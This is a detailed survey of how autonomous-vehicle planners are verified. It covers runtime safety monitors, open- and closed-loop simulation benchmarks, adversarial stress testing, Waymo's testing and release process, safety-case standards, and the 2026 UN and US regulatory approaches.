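**A second way of detecting obstacles.** Perception Simplex adds a simple geometric algorithm that finds obstacles in laser scans. It does not need to recognise what an obstacle is, only that something is there. This makes it possible to prove which obstacles the algorithm will detect. At distance *x*, it detects any obstacle whose height is at least:

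minimum height = *ax* + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 60 centimetres high from 50 metres away, and one 30 centimetres high from 20 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² must then drive no faster than 65 km/h to guarantee that it can stop in time for the taller obstacle, and no faster than 39 km/h for the lower one.

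The researchers tested the system in simulation by deliberately making the main perception software miss obstacles. The guarantee does not cover obstacles below the minimum height or conditions outside the algorithm's stated limits. The algorithm also does not predict where a detected pedestrian will walk.

**Making the planner show its evidence.** Guajardo and colleagues' monitor does not interpret sensor data itself. The driving software must send it a "certificate", which here means a set of laser measurements sorted into objects. The sensor can sign each measurement digitally so that the driving software cannot invent one. The monitor then checks that:

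- the points in each object are close together and move at similar speeds;
- every part of the area ahead contains at least one measurement;
- points labelled as ground are at ground level;
- no object is within the car's stopping distance.

The second test prevents the software from leaving out a region where it failed to detect something. In a simulation based on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, the monitor found that the bicycle was too close and would have ordered emergency braking. But the monitor cannot detect when the software has wrongly split one object into several. It may also reject a correct description of a surface that the laser hits at a shallow angle, and it does not yet account for sensor noise.

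Neither method can detect someone hidden behind a parked van. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) is designed for such blind spots. It follows an optimistic plan only if it also has a fallback that stays safe however other road users might move. Its guarantee holds only if the computed range of possible movements is never too small.

### Needless braking, unsafe stops and missing fallbacks

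A cautious check sometimes stops the car unnecessarily, which can be dangerous. Pek and Althoff's layer ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. Not every driver does. In the Munich recordings, the test driver was too close to the vehicle ahead in 26 of the 6,157 checks. If the car brakes hard for a hazard that doesn't exist, a driver following too closely may hit it. The proof would still hold, because that driver broke the rules.

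Perception Simplex is especially prone to needless stops because its only response is to stop completely. *Synergistic Simplex*, from the same group, reduces the problem by letting the planner try again before overriding it. It also lets the safety layer use lanes detected by a neural network, although safety standards normally forbid such unverified inputs. Bansal and colleagues justify this by treating lane detection and obstacle detection as independent, since neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensors, so low sun or heavy rain could still cause errors in both at once.

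The check can also assume less extreme behaviour from others. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses each human driver's recent actions to learn what that driver might do next, and computes a smaller range of possible positions. The proof that a fallback always exists then holds only if the driver's actions stay within the learned limits until the next update. An emergency stop could exceed those limits, as it could with SafeCast's.

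Even a justified stop can leave the car in a bad place. Pek and Althoff count a standstill as safe only in suitable areas, because a rule that accepted any standstill would let the car stop on a railway crossing. A safe manoeuvre may also leave the car unable to reach its destination. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore predicts each command's outcome and rejects commands that would make the trip impossible. In simulated highway driving with deliberately faulty commands, conventional safety checks did not detect such problems.

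The most serious gap arises when a check rejects a plan and has no verified alternative. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that tests recovery manoeuvres before driving them but brakes if none passes. The braking does not have to pass the same test, so there is less assurance that it is safe. It is a sensible last resort, but the car may already be too close to an obstacle to stop in time. To rule this out, the safety layer has to reject any plan that would leave the car without a verified escape, including many that would have ended safely.

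## What does closed-loop testing show?

A runtime check protects only against the dangers that its rules and sensors cover, so developers also test how the whole system drives. The easiest of these tests to run is the open-loop test, which compares the system's plans with recorded human driving. A planner can closely match the human driver in this test and still drive badly.

In a recording, the car is always where the human driver put it. When a planner drives, each small error moves the car to a position rarer in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger. A car whose heading is off by 4 degrees drifts 0.7 metres sideways over 10 metres, which is more than the spare room on either side of the car in the steering experiment described earlier. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a driving model called garage. When the car was on the human's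 recorded path through junctions, garage's planned position two seconds ahead lay outside a one-metre corridor around that path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove the car itself, the share rose to 12%.

Recorded traffic also does not react to the planner's car. If a planner brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded vehicle behind drives through the planner's car. If a planner pulls out in front of a lorry, the recorded lorry keeps its speed, although a real driver would probably brake.

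### The nuPlan comparison of 2023

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, showed how misleading open-loop scores can be. They used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and tested planners on 1,118 scenes of 15 seconds each. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan follows the human's path. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Both run from 0 to 100:

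| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network, ignores other road users | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Car-following formula | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules that score 15 variations of IDM | 42 | 93 | 92 |
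| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | Replay | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open uses only the centre line of the route and the car's own motion, yet it had the best open-loop score of any planner. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, was more than twenty years old and beat every purely learned planner in closed loop. It sets the car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead:

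acceleration = *a* × [1 − (speed / target speed)^*δ* − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration and *δ* is a constant. A car at its target speed with exactly the desired gap therefore brakes gently, at a rate of *a*.

PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that the open-loop score can be irrelevant to driving. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan. Dauner and colleagues trained a network to change only the rest of the plan, which doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left the closed-loop scores unchanged. A preliminary version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which counted both types of score.

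The closed-loop scores have weaknesses too. nuPlan gives planners the true positions of all objects, so they cannot fail because of perception. The reacting vehicles follow a version of IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that this may favour planners that use the same formula. The recorded human drive's score dropped from 94 to 80 in reacting traffic because a replay cannot respond when other vehicles move differently than they did in the recording.

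Learned planners have since overtaken the rule-based PDM-Closed on NAVSIM's original test, where the best now scores 95.6 using sensor data and PDM-Closed scores 89.1 using true positions. However, Gao and colleagues cite a closed-loop test of 28 kinds of safety-critical events in which the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%.

### What responds to the planner in each test

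*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that common benchmarks differ in how closed-loop they are. The main options are:

| Test | What responds to the planner |
|---|---|
| Open-loop comparison | Nothing |
| NAVSIM, first version | The simulated car follows the plan for four seconds, but the planner gets no new input |
| nuPlan with replayed traffic | The car's position, and the planner replans from it |
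| NAVSIM, second version | The car and other vehicles, but not pedestrians; the planner makes further plans from images prepared in advance |
| nuPlan with reacting traffic | The car and other vehicles |
| Bench2Drive | The car, other road users and the camera images, which a game engine draws |
| HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey | The car and the camera images, which software reconstructs from real recordings; in HUGSIM, other vehicles too |
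| Closed track | The real car, its sensors, brakes and tyres; other road users are usually dummies or follow a script |

In the first version of NAVSIM, the planner makes one four-second plan from real sensor data. A simulated controller follows the plan in 0.1-second steps while other road users follow their recorded paths. This avoids generating new images, but the planner never has to recover from its own errors.

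Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to test recovery. Before testing any planner, their software reconstructs each scene in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would see from up to about 20 positions around the place the human driver reached after four seconds. The positions are 0.5 metres apart sideways and 5 metres apart along the road. The planner makes a new plan from each one. The second-stage score is a weighted average, with most of the weight on the positions closest to where the planner's first plan ended, and the final score is the first-stage score times the second. IDM controls the other vehicles in both stages.

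This method takes about 13 plans per scene, compared with the 80 that nuPlan needs for eight seconds of closed-loop driving. Across 83 planners, its results explained 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. But the prepared positions lie near the human driver's path, so the method doesn't test how a planner would respond to the views it would get after drifting far from that path.

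**Bench2Drive.** This benchmark runs in the CARLA simulator and consists of 220 short routes with 44 types of traffic situation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give its main formula:

driving score = the average over routes of (percentage of the route completed × a penalty factor for each infraction)

The benchmark multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that stops halfway without hitting anyone. The benchmark therefore also reports the success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction.

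On a closed track, the physics is real, but each run takes time and engineers have to think of the scenario first. They can also combine a real car with simulated traffic, as Pek and Althoff did in one of their BMW tests.

### Scores in 2026

These are the best results in the comparisons published by Cao, Rao, Wang and their colleagues:

| Benchmark | Planner | Score out of 100 | For comparison |
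|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | DriveSTA-Scale | 95.6 | Recorded human drive, 94.6 |
| NAVSIM, second version, hard scenes | DriveZero-Scale | 57.1 | PDM-Closed with true positions, 56.6 |
| HUGSIM | DriveSTA-Scale | 46.7 | DrivoR, a planner that scores 93.7 on NAVSIM, 35.7 |
| Bench2Drive | SparseDriveV2 | 89.2 | UniAD, an early camera-based planner, 45.8 |

Rao and colleagues trained their planner, DriveSTA-Scale, on real and synthetic scenes. SparseDriveV2 completed 70% of Bench2Drive's 220 routes without an infraction and failed the other 66 or so. Later in the year, *CLEAR* (2026) reported a higher driving score and success rate for its planner than for any planner it was compared with. It also reported that earlier methods failed every route on another CARLA benchmark, which has long routes.

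NAVSIM's score for avoiding at-fault collisions needs careful reading. Many planners score about 98 out of 100 over the 12,146 test scenes. The lost credit is:

(100 − 98) / 100 × 12,146 ≈ 243 scenes' worth

Hitting a static object loses only half the credit for a scene, so a score of 98 means that 243 to 486 scenes had an at-fault collision. DriveSTA-Scale's score of 99.3 means that about 85 to 170 did.

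These numbers are not a crash rate. The test scenes add up to 13.5 hours of driving, so 243 collisions would be 18 an hour. Human drivers have about one reported crash every 21,000 hours, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. The number of collisions is higher than it would be on the road because the planner cannot correct its plan during the four seconds, nobody else can brake, and the benchmark's designers removed easy scenes. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), a car that keeps its speed and direction scores 79 in unfiltered driving and 22 in the filtered scenes. The benchmark can also miss danger, because it leaves out collisions that are not the car's fault and errors that take longer than four seconds to build up.

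Planners that score well on NAVSIM can also lack basic driving skills. Gao and colleagues collected 269 junction turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. Four released models planned 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully but completed only 9–68% of the collected turns in closed loop, even though the closed-loop rules were more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. The most common failures were leaving the road or hitting something beside it, while at-fault collisions with vehicles made up about a tenth of failures.

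Wang and colleagues compared the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results of eight planners. The planners ranked similarly by total score on both benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between NAVSIM's collision score and the Bench2Drive driving score was only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight planners. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision score, 99.5, but came fifth in driving score.

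Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these results reports slow driving separately, which makes this explanation doubtful. The driving score also combines collisions with route completion and other infractions, so a weak correlation with it does not show that NAVSIM's collision score fails to predict collisions.

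### Searching for failures

Random tests waste most of their time on uneventful driving, so testers also use algorithms that look for failures. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls what other road users do, or adds errors to the sensor data, and learns from repeated simulations. Its reward is typically:

reward = a bonus for a collision + the sum of ln(probability) over the actions it chose

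Suppose the algorithm can cause a crash either by having a pedestrian step out, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or by having three drivers each do something with a probability of 1 in 100. The natural logs of the probabilities total −6.9 in the first case and −13.8 in the second, so the algorithm selects the first, which is the more plausible crash.

A more direct approach is adversarial traffic, in which software steers another vehicle towards the car. HUGSIM adds scripted vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one to collide with the car. Gao and colleagues found that replays of the human drive scored 0.88 out of 1 without added vehicles and 0.15 with them, whether or not one was steered at the car. A replay cannot react to the added vehicles, so the low score does not show how a person would have coped. Testers need a reference driver who can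 react, like the one described earlier, to decide whether a collision was avoidable.

Dense reinforcement learning trains the adversary mainly on the few moments when its actions affect safety, because it learns little from long stretches of harmless driving. If testers record how much more often the adversary acts dangerously than real drivers do, they can use importance sampling to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic from the test results.

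Gao and colleagues' turning experiment shows what a targeted search can reveal, although they chose the disturbances themselves instead of leaving the choice to an algorithm. They took turns that a model had passed, moved or rotated the car slightly at the junction entry, and counted how many turns it then failed:

| Change at the junction entry | garage | Gao and colleagues' model | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
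| Moved 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| Rotated 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 6° towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

Rotating the car slightly outwards made WA-JEPA fail nearly a third of its turns, a weakness that testing only inward rotations would have missed. Of 71 turns that the models had failed, 36 succeeded when the researchers rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. Three succeeded when they rotated each plan by the same angle in a random direction.

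A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. The algorithm may have got stuck, or the dangerous situation may involve something the algorithm could not change.

### Waymo's simulator and critic

Waymo builds its testing around three AI systems, which it calls the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. The Simulator generates traffic that reacts to the car, along with synthetic camera and laser data. Engineers can take a recorded scene and change the weather or time of day with a text prompt. The Critic checks road and simulation logs for bad driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. According to Waymo's 2026 post, the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles.

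Waymo uses these systems for training as well as testing. In simulation, the Driver learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The Critic flags poor driving on the road, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training examples. The updated Driver is then tested in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. Its release depends on a separate safety review.

Waymo says that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". That risk remains to some extent, because all three systems come from the same underlying model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Suppose the Driver makes a dangerous mistake in one scene out of 1,000 and the Critic misses 5% of such mistakes. If their errors are independent, one scene in 20,000 contains a mistake that the Critic misses. If they share a blind spot that makes the Critic miss a third of the Driver's mistakes,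 and it still misses 5% of the rest, the figure is about one in 2,700.

The Critic has an advantage over the Driver because it works from a log, which includes what happened next. A pedestrian whom the Driver missed may be obvious a second later. Waymo also says that the Foundation Model's explicit objects and road features give the Critic verifiable signals. People review the evidence as well. Waymo has not published how often the Critic misses dangerous driving, or how often it misses the same things as the Driver.

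### Unrealistic simulators and missing scenarios

A simulator can model human behaviour inaccurately. In the second stage of NAVSIM v2, simulated vehicles keep strictly to the centre of their lanes and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. A planner that relies on others to give way could therefore look safer than it is, and a planner that negotiates well with human drivers does not score higher for it.

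Rendered images can also differ from real ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with a planner trained only on real images. They replaced the real images with rendered ones from the same positions, then moved the viewpoint:

| Images | Accuracy of the planner's road and vehicle map | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, original position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, original position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
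| Rendered, shifted positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering made perception clearly worse but barely affected planning, whereas the shifted positions lowered the score by about 17 points. This suggests that the unfamiliar situation caused most of the drop. The result covers only one planner, and an average can hide the loss of one small but critical object, such as a distant cyclist.

Even the software that connects the planner to the simulator can distort the result. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes ignores the planner's steering and aims at the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of the frames. When they turned this off on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of VAD, a similar planner, stayed at about 52. With the standard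 controller, a program that ignored all sensor data and drove at a constant 5 m/s towards the route points scored 48.6.

A test also doesn't measure how a planner handles situations that the test's designers left out. A planner that can handle all 44 types of situation in Bench2Drive may still fail in others. An overall score can hide failures even in a common situation that the test includes. In HUGSIM, failed turns accounted for only 8–12% of the points that the models lost, which helps explain why the weakness Gao and colleagues found had gone unnoticed.

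### Training on the test metric

Many teams train their scorers on the same rules that are later used to grade them. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used NAVSIM's formula as the training target and then reported the NAVSIM score. Li and colleagues added scorers to DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser that predict all nine parts of the formula in NAVSIM's second version. The scorers still have to predict the results from sensor data, so a high score reflects real ability. But if the rules leave out a danger, neither the training nor the test will reveal it. Guo and colleagues also tested their planner on Bench2Drive, whose different rules provide a partly independent check.

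The metric can also reward behaviour that people would not choose. Rao and colleagues generated alternatives to the human's trajectory and kept those that passed strict safety checks. In 55% of the training scenes with such alternatives, at least one scored higher than the human. When the human scored below 95, the lost points almost always came from progress alone. A planner that outscores the human may therefore only be covering more distance in four seconds. NAVSIM measures progress against what PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, could safely achieve.

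Teams can also overfit by choosing which version of a planner to report. NAVSIM's first version has no standard validation set, as *S2Planner* (2026) notes, so each team has to set aside its own scenes for choosing between planner versions. Li and colleagues did this, but Rao and colleagues reported each training run's best result on the test benchmark. If ten versions were equally good and their test scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best score would be about 0.15 points too high on average, which is more than DriveSTA-Scale's 0.1-point lead over the next planner.

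Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern across simulators. Five of the models they tested had been trained on one of the three benchmarks, or had results reported on it, by their developers. These models passed 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two. The researchers also retrained an open-source lane-keeping system, partly on situations its own driving had led to. It improved from 19% to 76% on AlpaSim, where they trained it, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey, and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. Much of the improvement carried over to the other simulators, but a test on AlpaSim alone would have overstated it.

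### Does simulation agree with the road?

Most published evidence compares one simulation with another. The correlations for NAVSIM's second version use nuPlan as the reference, and Wang and colleagues use CARLA. Cao and colleagues say they do not claim a correlation with real-world driving.

Simulators based on real recordings can give very different results for the same model. WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns on HUGSIM, 33% on Odyssey and 9% on AlpaSim. The turns and camera set-ups differ, so the results need not match exactly. But the human drives passed at least 88% on each simulator, so the difficulty of the turns probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A prediction of how often WA-JEPA would fail on real roads would therefore depend heavily on which simulator was used.

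Waymo's road record is better evidence that a company can develop a safe system with heavy use of simulation. Over more than 100 million miles without a human driver, it reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. The record does not show how accurate the simulator is, because road testing, the onboard validation layer and human review also contributed. A direct test would use simulation to predict the rate of hard braking or near misses in a new city, then compare the prediction with the first million miles there. Waymo has not published such a comparison in its accounts of the Simulator, and it says driving without a human reveals situations that simulations may smooth over.

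## What do regulators and companies accept instead of a certificate?

Closed-loop tests produce evidence about a planner, but someone still has to decide whether that evidence justifies putting the car on the road. The main standards and regulations call for a safety case rather than a proof about the learned cost function. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

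### A short safety case

*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and test results, and the argument that links them. Developers split claims into smaller ones until they can support each directly with evidence.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city at up to 50 km/h. Its top claim is that they drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. One supporting claim is that a taxi causes an avoidable collision at most once in a million hours. Under that claim, the case might contain:

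| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The runtime check rejects every trajectory that comes too close to a detected road user | A proof about the program code |
| A safe stop is available whenever the check rejects a trajectory | A proof that assumes a minimum braking rate, and brake tests on wet and dry roads |
| Perception detects road users in time | Recorded drives with hand-labelled objects, and track tests with dummies |
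| The learned cost selects a dangerous trajectory at most once in 1,000 hours | Closed-loop simulation, and drives with a safety driver on board |

The learned cost appears only in the last row, where the evidence is statistical. If the check and perception together let through one dangerous trajectory in 1,000, the taxi has an avoidable collision once in a million hours, which is the rate claimed. Without the check, the learned cost would have to be a thousand times more reliable, and the company would need far more driving to show that it was.

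Multiplying the two rates assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose 1% of the dangerous selections happen because perception has missed a pedestrian, and the check uses the same list of detected objects. The check lets all of these through, and the collision rate rises to one collision in about 91,000 hours, eleven times the limit. Better evidence for the last row would not reveal this error, because the error is in the argument.

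Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method adds "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, to the safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on this method. In the taxi example, the shared list of objects is a defeater, which the company could answer with a second way of detecting obstacles.

### What the standards ask for

Four standards cover most of what a developer has to argue:

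| Standard | Danger it addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A hazard analysis, safety goals with a rating for each, tests that trace back to requirements, and a safety case |
| ISO 21448 | A system that works as designed but performs too poorly, and foreseeable misuse | A search for situations that the system handles badly, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
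| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | Safety requirements for the component and its training data, an argument that it meets them, and monitoring in use |
| UL 4600 | Anything that could make an autonomous vehicle unsafe | A safety case that covers a long list of topics, including machine learning, and an independent assessment of it |

A misranking usually falls under ISO 21448. In the pedestrian example, the planner kept its speed although every part of the software worked as intended, so a search for faults would have found none. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also connects this standard with rare and unfamiliar situations in perception and planning.

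None of the four requires a mathematical proof about a learned component. ISO 26262 recommends but does not require formal verification for software with the strictest safety ratings, and UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance. A developer may submit a proof, such as the one for the safe following distance, or test results with an explanation of why they are sufficient.

A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on the safety of the whole driving system, from design to monitoring after deployment. It covers cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it came out.

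### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules have two versions because countries admit cars to the market in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Neither version covers driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

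UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and the official summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describe five main duties:

| Element | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety management | Run an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the test tools are credible |
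| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the system can perform the entire driving task safely |
| Monitoring in service | Track how the vehicles perform after deployment and report it |
| Data recording | Store safety-relevant data in the vehicle and make it available for oversight |

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. The session report appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

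The car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Under a proposed guidance text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer explains how it applies this standard. The manufacturer may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, describe the behaviour expected of a good driver, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not rank these options. Two companies could therefore meet different standards under the same wording. For example, a reference driver who brakes earlier avoids more collisions, so a car compared with that driver has to avoid more as well.

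Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries that are party to the underlying agreement and gave them six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest.

The Global Technical Regulation does not bind anyone automatically. Each country that signed the agreement behind it is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, and must give a reason if it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the global one.

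GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of papers for UN meetings in October 2026 show that much remains unresolved. Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 for which the text doesn't specify how authorities should assess compliance. Japan proposed a study of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. It was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the cause of an accident.

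The Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would check how a company handles its data, training and updates. The system would not require special tests for AI products or a new approval for each updated model. This would spare companies long delays. But retraining a scorer can change its ranking of any pair of trajectories, so the company's own tests would have to catch a new misranking before the update reached the road.

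Monitoring also needs measures that warn of danger before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested two on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.83. An AUC of 0.88 means that when a random crash is paired with a random stretch of normal driving, the normal driving looks more dangerous about 12% of the time. These measures can show a trend across a fleet, but they are too imprecise to determine whether one manoeuvre was safe.

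### Approval in the European Union

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 requires a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use. It also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must consider, and criteria for judging simulation results. Successful manufacturers receive a "type-approval certificate", which is an official approval rather than a proof of safety.

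In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that this process never resolves the uncertainty about how the cars will behave. Authorities limit where the cars may drive and test how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios, without examining how its components work. Road testing and surveillance after approval make it hard to separate testing from deployment. Eriksson concludes that regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market, and that the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

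Some uncertainty at approval is unavoidable, since no test programme of practical size can measure the rate of rare fatal crashes. Conventional cars also have defects that emerge only after sale. But a driver who buys a conventional car controls it and accepts some of its risk, while a pedestrian or road worker has not agreed to any. Eriksson's argument is therefore most relevant to how quickly a company must report a dangerous pattern after approval and who can then take the cars off the road.

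### Self-certification and competency tests in the United States

No federal authority in the United States approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. States decide who may operate these systems (*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, 2026). NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and can investigate defects and oversee recalls.

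NHTSA now wants to add tests of driving behaviour. *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said it would identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. He wants manufacturers to know for certain whether a vehicle meets the requirements, and aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The agency will first seek comments from the public and the industry.

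NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. The new version may include chapters on safety cases, testing methods, behavioural competencies and driving in work zones. The agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027 and may extend the deadline.

Pass/fail tests would give companies and regulators a clearer answer than a safety case, which two reviewers can judge differently. They would also make it easier to require competence at a specific task, such as stopping for a school bus. But companies would know the tests in advance and could train for them, as some teams already do with NAVSIM's rules. NHTSA could make a pass more informative by varying the details of each test scene without announcing them.

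### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* summarises the company's 2025 paper on how it makes release decisions. Waymo reviews readiness before it releases a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The review applies twelve acceptance criteria, which together cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended place and use, reduces known risks, and has monitoring that can detect new ones.

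The standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk to remain. Waymo sets targets for that remaining risk in advance, and a steering committee and a Safety Board help decide whether a release meets them. The findings become part of a wider safety case. After deployment, the company compares crash data with its predictions.

Publishing the criteria lets others examine the process, and Waymo notes that the industry has no agreed way to make this decision. But Waymo chooses the targets, produces most of the evidence and makes the decision. The summary gives no figures for the targets, so outside readers cannot tell how much risk Waymo accepts.

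### Fewer injury crashes

Waymo's published comparisons show roughly 80% fewer injury crashes for its driverless cars than for human drivers.

For every 1,000 injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, Waymo's cars had about 200. The Waymo figure is a count, but the human figure is an estimate, which Waymo based on police-reported crashes in the areas where its cars drive and adjusted for unreported crashes. If the estimate were 30% too high, the true human figure would be 769 and the reduction would still be 74%. An error in the estimate is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

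The comparison has other limits. Crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the average driver is an easier standard to meet than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. The total also combines many software versions. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles probably come from city streets, and the average could hide a much worse record on freeways.

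### Cars in construction zones

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The dates up to June come from the recall report that Waymo filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the rest from CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned work zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes. |
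| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Its Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 driving systems. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June. |
| November | Three cars enter a closed work zone near Burlingame, and another tries to pass highway patrol cars that are slowing traffic. |
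| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |

Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. City service continues, but California will lift its ban only after the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

The recall report gives two possible causes, which may have occurred together. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause resembles a ranking error. For example, a planner that assigns a penalty of 30 to staying near a hazard in its own lane and 20 to entering the lane behind the cones will enter the closed lane, even if perception has identified every cone. The report does not specify whether the planner learned its priorities or followed a written rule. Waymo's onboard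 validation layer also failed to keep the cars out, perhaps because it did not recognise the closures either.

The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of work zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and enable remote staff to help more. The November incidents still happened, so Waymo had either underestimated the remaining risk in its review or accepted it as within the target.

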